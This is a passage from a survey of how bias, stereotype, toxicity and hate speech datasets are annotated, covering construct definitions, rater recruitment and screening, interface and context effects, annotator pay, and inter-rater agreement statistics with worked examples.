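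Experience still seems to help with fine-grained labels. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers marked biased words in short news statements. Agreement among all three had an alpha of 0.47, compared with 0.61 between the two most experienced. In one statement, one researcher marked "on abortion rights", while the other two marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". After a discussion, they settled on "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling".

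### Three constructs called "bias"

These corpora use "bias" for at least three constructs. The invented sentences below show that each can occur without the other two:

| Sentence | Group stereotype | Demeaning treatment | Political or journalistic slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are naturally good with children." | Yes | No | No |
| "Nobody cares what gay people think." | No | Yes | No |
| "The senator's reckless tax scheme cleared its first vote." | No | No | Yes |

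FairPrism separates the first two constructs and leaves out the third, slant. Social Bias Frames combines the first two and sometimes touches on politics, as in a post whose implied statements include "liberals are stupid". BABE covers only slant, and BEADs puts all three under one label.

A combined label can hide a complete failure on one construct. Raza and colleagues report an accuracy of about 85% for their best bias detectors. The datasets they list as political supplied 7,000 of the 50,000 records, or 14%. If the test records have the same mix, a detector that is right on 90% of the other records and on only 55% of the political ones, barely better than guessing, would still get

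0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85.

This is only an illustration, since Raza and colleagues don't report accuracy by source. But it shows that a newspaper can't tell from their overall figure whether the detector would recognise slanted reporting.

### Using one label in place of another

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether existing detectors of toxicity and hate speech could find the harms labelled in FairPrism. They used a version of the language model ByT5 trained to detect hate speech and two versions of Detoxify, a toxicity detector trained on Jigsaw's corpora. The last two columns show how many texts each detector flagged among those with only one type of harm.

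| Detector | Overall F1 | Stereotyping only | Demeaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 0.58 | 64% | 46% |
| Detoxify | 0.60 | 25% | 52% |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.59 | 22% | 47% |

The three detectors have nearly the same F1 scores but different strengths. Both versions of Detoxify missed at least three quarters of the texts that were only stereotyping, while ByT5 was better at detecting those than demeaning texts. The test was strict, because a text counted as harmful if just one of its three raters found it stereotyping or demeaning. That could explain why all the scores are low, but it doesn't easily explain why the detectors' strengths differ. The detectors are also small and old. A current language model might do better, but testing this would still require separate labels for stereotyping and demeaning texts.

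In FairPrism, the models' texts averaged 0.83 for demeaning content and 0.77 for stereotyping, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages are similar, but the same texts didn't necessarily score high on both.

Labels for one construct can help train a model to detect a related one. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025), three raters labelled bias and stereotypes separately, and a model trained on both tasks became better at detecting bias. This suggests that the two share features, but a detector's score on one can't replace a test on the other.

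Methods don't transfer well even between types of media bias. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes MBIB, a benchmark that combines 22 datasets and covers nine types of media bias, and reports that no single algorithm could handle every type. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) uses a dataset based on several definitions of media bias to address the underlying problem.

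### Stereotype benchmarks without a clear construct

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four benchmarks that use pairs of sentences to test language systems for stereotyping. Typically, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other is a slightly altered version, and a system that consistently favours the first counts as biased. Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often fail to state clearly what they measure. They also listed flaws in individual pairs, such as unclear stereotypes and mismatched alternatives. Depending on the benchmark, 0% to 58% of the tests had none of these flaws.

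Rauh and colleagues draw on this criticism in two examples. The sentences in one pair differ only in whether Black people "will" or "won't" steal, so the pair contrasts a stereotype with its denial. The other pair contrasts two kinds of people, by describing a man who grew up in a housing project first as poor and then as rich. A preference for the first sentence means something different in each case, but a benchmark's total score counts both the same way. Some stereotypes are also so harmful that a model should never produce them, however likely it is to produce the alternative.

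The problem also affects stereotype detectors, because researchers test them on the same sentences. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) evaluates detectors partly on StereoSet, one of the four benchmarks. A sentence's label in StereoSet may depend on its role in a pair, but the detector has to judge the sentence alone. StereoSet also has no examples about age. The study therefore adds a sample of more realistic texts, which people labelled on the same scale as FairPrism's: "not at all", "somewhat" or "very stereotyping".

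Other designers have tried to state and check their constructs more carefully. BBQ, a set of questions that tests language models for stereotyped answers, links every stereotype to an outside source. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) also had Bangladeshi students read each question template and choose the group that the stereotype points to, to confirm that the stereotype is recognisable in Bangladesh. For stereotypes about mental health, at least 90% of their choices matched the intended group. *MISO-BR* (2026), a corpus for detecting misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, includes its full rater guide, with counterexamples and a flowchart, so outsiders can compare the construct with the instructions, which they can't do for many older corpora.

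A written definition doesn't always keep constructs separate, though. *IndRegBias* (2026), a dataset of social media comments about Indian regions, defines regional bias as spreading a positive or negative stereotype about a region's people, politics or culture. Raters score its severity from 0 to 3, where 3 means strong bias that promotes discrimination, racism or dehumanisation. The scale therefore begins with stereotypes and ends with something closer to demeaning treatment. A widespread and damaging stereotype might never score a 3 if it is expressed in friendly language.

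### Bias that one text can't show

Some kinds of bias are only visible when a rater compares texts. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes "he was a doctor". The sentence is harmless, but if the model describes doctors as male much more often than as any other gender, the pattern may be harmful. They call this distributional harm. Labelling each sentence as biased or unbiased can't capture it, and might lead raters to flag harmless sentences. This may have happened with the BEADs example about male managers.

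Omission poses a similar problem in news, because a rater has to know what the article left out, either from memory or from other coverage. *You Are What You Read* (2026), a dataset of Hindi political news with three expert raters per article, includes omission among its labels. The team started with nine types of bias, checked how common each was in 200 articles, and kept clickbait, selection, framing and omission.

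In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), raters judge one fact at a time and see how accounts with other political stances cover the same story. They can call a fact biased for any of nine reasons, such as spin, sensationalism or flawed logic. Under the manual, a fact isn't biased merely because the other accounts don't mention it. Agreement between raters on 430 facts was 0.458. This score isn't directly comparable with BABE's 0.40, because it uses a different coefficient and excludes facts that any rater had marked as already covered.

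*BAIT* (2026) instead labels cues in news articles that could trigger a reader's own cognitive biases. Raters label only what is in the text and don't guess at the writer's intention. During training, the team dropped several biases that had no reliable signs in the wording, and wrote rules for pairs of categories that raters tended to confuse. The dataset covers just 50 articles. Two raters labelled them, and a third person reviewed every label.

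## Who labels the texts, and by what procedure?

Once a team has a finished schema, it still has to choose raters, word the questions, train or test the raters, assign the texts and decide whose answers to discard. Harvey and colleagues found that published studies often don't report these decisions, although any of them can change the labels.

### Labelling personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, studied personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They first drew 37,611 comments at random, but only 0.9% turned out to be attacks. To get more examples, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The labelling went as follows:

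1. They tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. It asked whether the comment contained "a personal attack or harassment". Raters could also mark whether an attack targeted the recipient or a third party, or merely quoted someone else.
2. They recruited raters on Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each a ten-question test with a pass mark of 70%. This excluded roughly the worst 2%.
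3. At least ten raters labelled each comment, because experiments had shown that further raters added little.
4. During the work, about one question in ten was a hidden test question with a known answer.
5. They deleted contradictory answers, where one rater had called the same comment both an attack and not an attack. They also dropped comments that most raters said weren't in English.

The raters' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, which was in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour.

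The entry test was lenient, since someone who flipped a coin for every question would pass about 17% of the time. But it contained a balanced mix of attacks and harmless comments, so a rater who always answered "no" would get only about half of it right. On the randomly sampled comments, where attacks are rare, the same rater would be right 99% of the time.

Choosing a question's wording by how well annotators agree on the answers is riskier. "Does the comment contain a swear word?" would probably have produced higher agreement, but it would miss polite attacks. The versions that Wulczyn and colleagues tried were presumably all about attacks, which reduced the risk, but this kind of trial can't show which version measures attacks best.

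### Crowd workers, students, experts and targeted groups

Having ten raters label each of 115,737 comments takes more than 1.1 million judgements. Even at ten seconds each, that is about 80 weeks of full-time work, which few teams could pay experts to do. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), experts tend to agree with each other more than untrained crowd workers do, but they are expensive and hard to find in large numbers. Crowd workers are more likely to look for keywords, so they may label more posts as hate speech.

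Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label texts as racist or sexist. Calling these labels wrong assumes that the activists' judgement is correct, but Goyal and colleagues also cite a warning that activists can be biased.

The majority label from several crowd workers can agree with an expert more closely than a single worker's label does. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a German project on TikTok hate speech, an expert relabelled 120 texts without seeing the crowd's labels. Kappa, which measures agreement on the same scale as alpha, was 0.47 between pairs of crowd workers, 0.65 on average between the expert and a single worker, and 0.73 between the expert and the crowd's majority. Taking the majority label evidently removed some individual mistakes. With only one expert, though, it's impossible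 to tell whether the expert or the majority was right when they differed.

Trained students cost less than specialists and can receive more guidance than an anonymous crowd. For ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues had students practise on two batches of five threads, with a feedback meeting after each batch. The students' kappa for toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across four languages. Experts reached 0.35 in English and 0.32 in Dutch. Expertise brought no obvious gain in consistency, but the two groups labelled different comments, so the comparison is not evidence that students are better.

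Training doesn't guarantee high agreement either. The raters for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) went through three rounds of training and reached an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity. The crowdworkers for Social Bias Frames reached 0.51 for offensiveness, though on different texts. Small trained teams are also vulnerable to people leaving. Only three of the six TRuST raters were still available for the last stage, marking the toxic words.

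Some of the knowledge that labelling requires is hard to teach in a few sessions, which is one reason *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, trained native speakers. Members of a targeted group may also recognise insults that outsiders miss. One earlier project asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists. Bäumler and colleagues report that, for the CONAN dataset, 111 people from three non-governmental organisations wrote typical examples of the hate speech they met in their work.

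Raters can also improve the schema. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), raters had to separate anti-autistic speech from speech against disabled people in general, and explicit from implicit forms. They struggled with these distinctions, so they helped design a simpler yes/no scheme focused on the target's identity. The new scheme solved this practical problem but changed the construct being measured.

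Teams can divide the labelling between crowd workers and experts. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), crowd workers sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate, and experts then assigned the implicit ones to finer categories. The crowd handled the easier question on a large scale, which left the experts far fewer tweets to read. However, experts in such an arrangement never see the implicit hate that the crowd misses.

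### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Raters also need to know whether to apply a rule or give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive.

*Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) describes a prescriptive rule for labelling software developers' messages. Raters must label calling oneself or one's own work "dumb" as non-toxic, even if they find it unpleasant. The survey in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used descriptive labelling instead, asking people how toxic or offensive they found each sentence.

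Prescriptive labels suit a website that wants a detector to enforce its content policy. Outsiders can read the labelling guidelines and challenge them. If raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, so the team can look for the fault and fix it. But no guidelines cover every case, and somebody has to decide whose view of toxicity they reflect.

Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ, or a website that wants to estimate how many users would accept a moderator's decision. Disagreement may then be what the researcher wants to record, so low agreement doesn't mean the data is bad. But a survey of opinion needs a suitable sample. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views of a text takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, while most datasets have only a few per text. They mention a study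 with 641 raters, but it covered just 15 texts.

To compare the approaches, they took 200 tweets and randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled every tweet as hateful or not:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
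| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the detailed guidelines. Raters in the control group had a definition (abusive, and targeted at a protected group) but not the guidelines, and they agreed no more than people who gave their own opinion. The tweets were difficult, and three earlier raters had split two to one on each, so raters in all three groups would probably agree more on ordinary tweets.

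Many corpora fall between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues judged 11 corpora by their published instructions. They placed *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* at the descriptive end and Dynamically Generated Hate Speech at the prescriptive end. OLID leans prescriptive, though its guidelines are brief. The datasets of Davidson and of Talat and Hovy fit neither approach, because they give raters definitions or criteria that still depend on personal judgement, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic". When raters of these datasets disagree, users can't tell whether one made a mistake or they have different opinions.

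### Screen layout and question order

A question's on-screen layout can also change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to one of five layouts. All five used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three workers rated each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Answers "offensive" | Answers "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
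| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters applied the hate speech label a quarter more often in the fourth layout than in the first. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because raters who had ticked one box didn't think hard about the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, since it needs the fewest clicks. In the two layouts with separate batches, raters applied each label more often when it came first, possibly because they were tired by the second batch.

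Question order had a larger effect in a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. If teams studying two websites or two periods had used different labelling screens, readers could easily mistake a difference like this for one between the websites or periods.

Some of these effects carry over to detectors trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT separately on each layout's labels and tested each version on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, they averaged each version's accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets. The version trained on single-screen labels scored lowest, at 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others.

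Labels from language models also depend on the design of the labelling task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven models in 12 versions of the task. The estimated prevalence had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across versions, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 across the five layouts used with human raters.

Designers must also choose how much text should get one label. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people constantly interrupt each other. Her team decided to label whole exchanges instead of sentences because they expected annotators to agree more often. Three references to a woman's sex life in one exchange therefore counted once, even though repetition might influence a jury.

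### What raters see of the conversation

In most corpora, raters see each comment on its own, although the surrounding conversation can change how it reads. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile but answers a question about the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Experiments in which raters judge the same texts with and without context have had conflicting results, which *Graphically Speaking* (2025) compares.

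*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) found that context made Wikipedia comments look slightly more toxic. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) found that context made tweets look much less abusive. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) added a label for counter-speech (replies that oppose hate).

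| Experiment | Texts | Context | Effect of adding context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and thread title | Toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 Civil Comments | Previous comment | Toxicity score fell for 24.3%, rose for 9.6% |
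| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | Previous comment | Of replies that were counter-speech in context, only 26.2% had that label without it |

The Wikipedia result rests on few comments. With context, nine changed from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless. In a larger test by the same team, labellers also found more toxicity with context, marking 1.5% of 10,000 comments as toxic, compared with 0.6% of 10,000 others shown without it.

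The type of text may explain much of the conflict. On Wikipedia, a reply like "Great argument!" can look friendly until raters see the insult before it. On Twitter, friends often swear at each other, and context shows that they are joking. In Menini and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between swear words and the abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, in conversations that were mostly positive or neutral.

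Menini and colleagues also report that longer context made tweets seem less abusive, but part of this trend comes from differences between the tweets in short and long threads. Raters labelled 12% of tweets as abusive when they saw one earlier tweet, and 6% when they saw six or more. When raters saw no context, the rates for the same two groups of tweets were 20% and 14%.

Xenos and colleagues' scores need similar caution because the study compared ten original raters per comment with five new ones who saw the context. If one of the ten had found a comment toxic, five raters couldn't produce the same score, so some scores would have changed even without context. When the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same.

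Context matters far more for counter-speech. Without it, raters called 55.1% of the counter-speech neutral and 18.7% hateful. A detector trained on such labels could flag people who object to hate. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 38% of all labels differed with and without context, although their abstract says most did. They searched for conversations containing hateful words, so context probably changes fewer labels in ordinary threads.

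Showing raters more context doesn't ensure that they use it. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to ignore long context, so they showed only the previous comment and title, and asked whether the previous comment was more, less or equally toxic. Yu and colleagues made raters click to reveal the reply after a short delay. Projects with small, instructed teams can show more context. The seven raters in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) saw the ten preceding messages.

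Labels can remain uncertain because raters may need to know who is speaking or how. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), raters initially agreed unanimously on the toxicity of only 66% of samples. They couldn't tell, for example, whom or what a Spanish speaker was calling a "monster". Although discussion can't supply missing facts, the raters reached a consensus on all samples but one after long discussions.

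### Screening raters and removing bad work

Entry tests vary in strictness. *Latent Hatred* required a score of at least 90% on a five-question test, so raters failed if they made a single mistake. Many teams also test raters during the work. Menini and colleagues included an example with a known answer after every few tweets, so that one item in five was a check. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* added two attention checks to each survey and discarded responses from people who failed them or finished too quickly.

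Hidden questions about toxicity can check whether raters are paying attention, but they can also measure whether raters share the designers' opinion, which is a problem in descriptive labelling. The instructions for *Ruddit* (2021), a set of Reddit comments ranked by offensiveness, encouraged raters to follow their instincts. Yet the team barred anyone who scored below 70% on hidden questions, discarded all their answers and had others redo the work. This removed careless raters, but if the hidden questions were debatable, it also removed people with unusual instincts.

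Yu and colleagues accepted only workers in the US with a 95% approval rate on at least 100 earlier tasks, and blocked people who averaged under five seconds on more than ten tasks. They then used a program called MACE to estimate each rater's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. They deleted all answers by the lowest-ranked rater, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The stopping rule partly determines the final alpha, so that figure isn't independent evidence that the labels are reliable. If a minority of raters consistently found jokes about short men hateful, the procedure could delete their answers along with the spammers'.

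Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of bad labels, and removing raters only helps with some of them:

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater overlooks a threat | More training, feedback or removal |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't mention sarcasm | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility | The text is too short to interpret | More context, or leaving the text out |
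| Subjectivity | Raters have different views on swearing | A clearer rule or schema |
| Identity | A crowd worker pastes in a chatbot's answer where the team wanted a human opinion | Removal |

The examples are invented, but two of the ten researchers interviewed mentioned crowd workers using language models when they weren't wanted. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large groups of raters. If the instructions caused the disagreement, new raters would have disagreed too.

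### Pay and exposure to toxic texts

Raters may read hundreds of insults and threats in a row. Röttger and colleagues warned theirs about offensive content beforehand, let them withdraw at any time and paid them at least £16 an hour. Schouten and colleagues also told their student raters they could stop if the exposure became too much. These safeguards give raters some control, but they don't show how much distress the work causes. They can also affect the labels, because if the people a slur targets stop first, the remaining answers will come from people who mind it less.

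How annotators are paid can affect how carefully they work, as well as whether they are treated fairly. Yu and colleagues paid $0.05 per task. Tasks took roughly ten seconds each in their pilot study, so this comes to about $18 an hour, not counting breaks or time spent looking for tasks. However, paying per task rewards speed. Kern and colleagues instead paid a fixed hourly wage above the US federal minimum.

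### What later users need to know

Röttger and colleagues published a data statement, a standard description of where a dataset's texts and labels come from. It covers how they selected the tweets, where the raters lived, how many were men and women, what they earned and whether an ethics board had approved the work. They also released the exact prompts and guidelines. For the corpora in this field, a later user would need at least:

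- the full instructions, the question wording and order, and an image of the screen
- the context that raters saw with each text
- how the team recruited, trained, tested and paid the raters
- how many raters and answers the team removed, and the agreement before and after
- each rater's separate answers
- whether raters saw anyone else's label first

Kern and colleagues warn that people who review suggested labels may rely on them too much. In TRuST, raters rechecked existing labels at later stages. In the harassment study, by contrast, the second rater of each private message did not see the first rater's label. For some languages in AfriHate, a label from an earlier stage counted as one of four votes, so a user who knew only that each tweet had four labels might assume that they all came from the same procedure.

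## How far do raters agree, and why do they differ?

When several people label the same texts, researchers can measure agreement as the percentage of identical answers, but this percentage is misleading when a label is rare.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read 100 comments and look for threats. Both flag the same 2 comments, each flags 3 more alone, and neither flags the other 92:

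| | Rater B: threat | Rater B: no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: threat | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A: no threat | 3 | 92 |

They gave the same answer for 94 comments, so their raw agreement is 94%. But each flagged only 5% of the comments. If they had placed their flags at random, they would have agreed on "threat" with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and on "no threat" with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or 90.5% of the time in total. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

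κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is low because both raters saw a threat in only 2 of the 8 comments that at least one of them flagged. The same raw agreement would give a much higher kappa for a common label. If both raters had flagged the same 47 comments, each had flagged 3 that the other did not, and neither had flagged the remaining 47, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

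Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a fixed number of raters per text. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some answers are missing, and it can count a dispute between 1 and 5 on a rating scale as worse than one between 1 and 2. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the example, the raters disagree on 6% of comments. Their 200 answers include 10 flags, so two answers drawn at random would differ about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.095, which is again about 0.37.

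All of these coefficients are unstable when a label is rare. If rater B had moved one flag to a comment that rater A had flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) reviews other criticisms, including that values from different experiments are hard to compare.

### Agreement on different dimensions

Raters agree more easily on some properties than on others. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, had four native speakers label 30-second segments of Punjabi songs, using the lyrics, sound and video. All four labelled the same 158 segments, which gave these values of Fleiss' kappa:

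| Dimension | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
| Misogyny | 0.67 |
| Toxicity overall | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.64 |
| Explicit, implicit or mixed toxicity | 0.61 |
| Severity | 0.57 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | 0.25 |
| Casteism | 0.00 |
| Hostility to a religion | Can't be calculated |

Raters can often recognise profanity from a single word, but they may need to know names and slang to recognise a gang reference. The last two rows reflect rarity more than disagreement. Very few of the shared segments had a casteism label. For religion, all the answers were identical, so the formula would have to divide by an expected disagreement of zero. Agreement on severity is partly agreement on toxicity, because raters had to enter "not applicable" for every segment they considered non-toxic.

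Only one person labelled each of the other 2,238 segments, so their reliability has to be inferred from the shared ones.

In another multi-label corpus, the ranking of the labels depends heavily on whether the measure corrects for chance. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election:

| Label | Raw agreement | Average Cohen's kappa | Average alpha |
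|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sensationalism | 68% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Satire | 92% | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Satire has the highest raw agreement and the lowest alpha, because most posts plainly aren't satire and the workers rarely agreed on which ones are. Wang and colleagues also report a much higher alpha of 0.62 for their human raters, but that figure averages only the best set of raters in each category. With 193 sets of 25 posts, raters in some sets will agree well by chance.

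*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey in which raters could tick several categories per comment. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time. The median kappa on the categories across groups of five raters was 0.10.

Raters can also disagree about where one category ends and another begins. In HateXplain, a corpus with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so every rater thought they were at least offensive.

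The answer options affect how much disagreement a benchmark shows. Measuring Hate Speech has an "unclear" option between its two definite answers. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) removed this "unclear" class, and the median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its former level. A yes/no benchmark could therefore look more reliable merely because it leaves out unsure raters' answers.

### Do raters' identities predict their labels?

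*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* is the largest study of this question. In its survey, 17,280 people in the US rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The researchers deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot study. Only 15% of comments received five identical ratings.

They then estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant:

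| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

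An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. Suppose raters who aren't LGBTQ+ call 20% of comments toxic. Their odds of calling a comment toxic are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.64 gives odds of 0.41 for LGBTQ+ raters, or 29% of comments.

Experiences and beliefs mattered about as much as demographic traits. However, participants answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

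Goyal and colleagues found much smaller differences. They formed three pools of US raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments, of which a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third African Americans. The table compares the African American and LGBTQ pools' odds of applying each label with the control pool's. The last column shows how often a pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one step on the rating scale.

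| Dimension | LGBTQ pool | African American pool | Comments with a large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) | 12% |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 | 9% |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 | 6% |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.8% |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.4–0.5% |

If raters in the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would mean that raters in the LGBTQ pool called less than 21% toxic. Training is one likely reason for the contrast with the larger survey. Goyal and colleagues' raters first took a 50-question test that explained their mistakes, and the contractor kept those with the highest scores, while the survey asked people for their own opinions. The comments also came from different websites, so we can't be sure that training explains the whole contrast.

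The rater pools differed little on average but more on individual comments, because differences in opposite directions were about equally common and largely cancelled out. Of the comments with a large difference, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those without a large difference. Threats had the fewest large differences but the highest odds ratios. Most comments clearly contain no threat, so the pools could agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the few doubtful cases.

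*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Its 828 raters judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, Jews and women. A language model wrote the original statements, and many also had machine-written context. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, and the two sides' labels differed for 27.5% of posts.

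Some of this disagreement would occur even if members and outsiders had the same views. If 70% of each group would call a post toxic, the chance that at least two of three raters from a group call it toxic is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78, so the two groups' majorities would differ 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 34% of the time.

Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asians did. Suvarna and colleagues call the first kind of error "amplified harm" and the second "missed harm", so they treat the group members' ratings as correct. This is reasonable because outsiders had to guess how a post would affect someone else. It would be less clearly reasonable if they had asked raters whether a post broke a website's rules.

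Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used a larger panel. They had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe, so the label covers much more than toxicity.

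Because every rater judged every conversation, differences between groups can't come from differences in the material. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each ethnic group, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Each group had between 13 and 25 members, so a few unusual raters could have changed its result.

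### How much does group membership explain?

In Wang and colleagues' election study, raters' political ideology was associated with their use of the "speculation" label (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.27) and the "hate speech" label (0.17). Raters further to the right applied "hate speech" more often. But only six of the 34 raters described themselves as conservative or very conservative, and the statistical tests treated roughly 3,000 answers as independent even though they came from so few people. One conservative who flagged many posts could therefore have produced much of the difference.

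A multilevel model reduces this problem by estimating a separate baseline for each rater and each text, so one strict rater no longer counts as hundreds of pieces of evidence about a group. The Rasch model, a related method, measures rater severity directly. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied multilevel models to four English corpora, including the 17,280-person survey. They tested up to 5,264 possible effects, covering rater traits, features of the wording and combinations of the two, and used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero.

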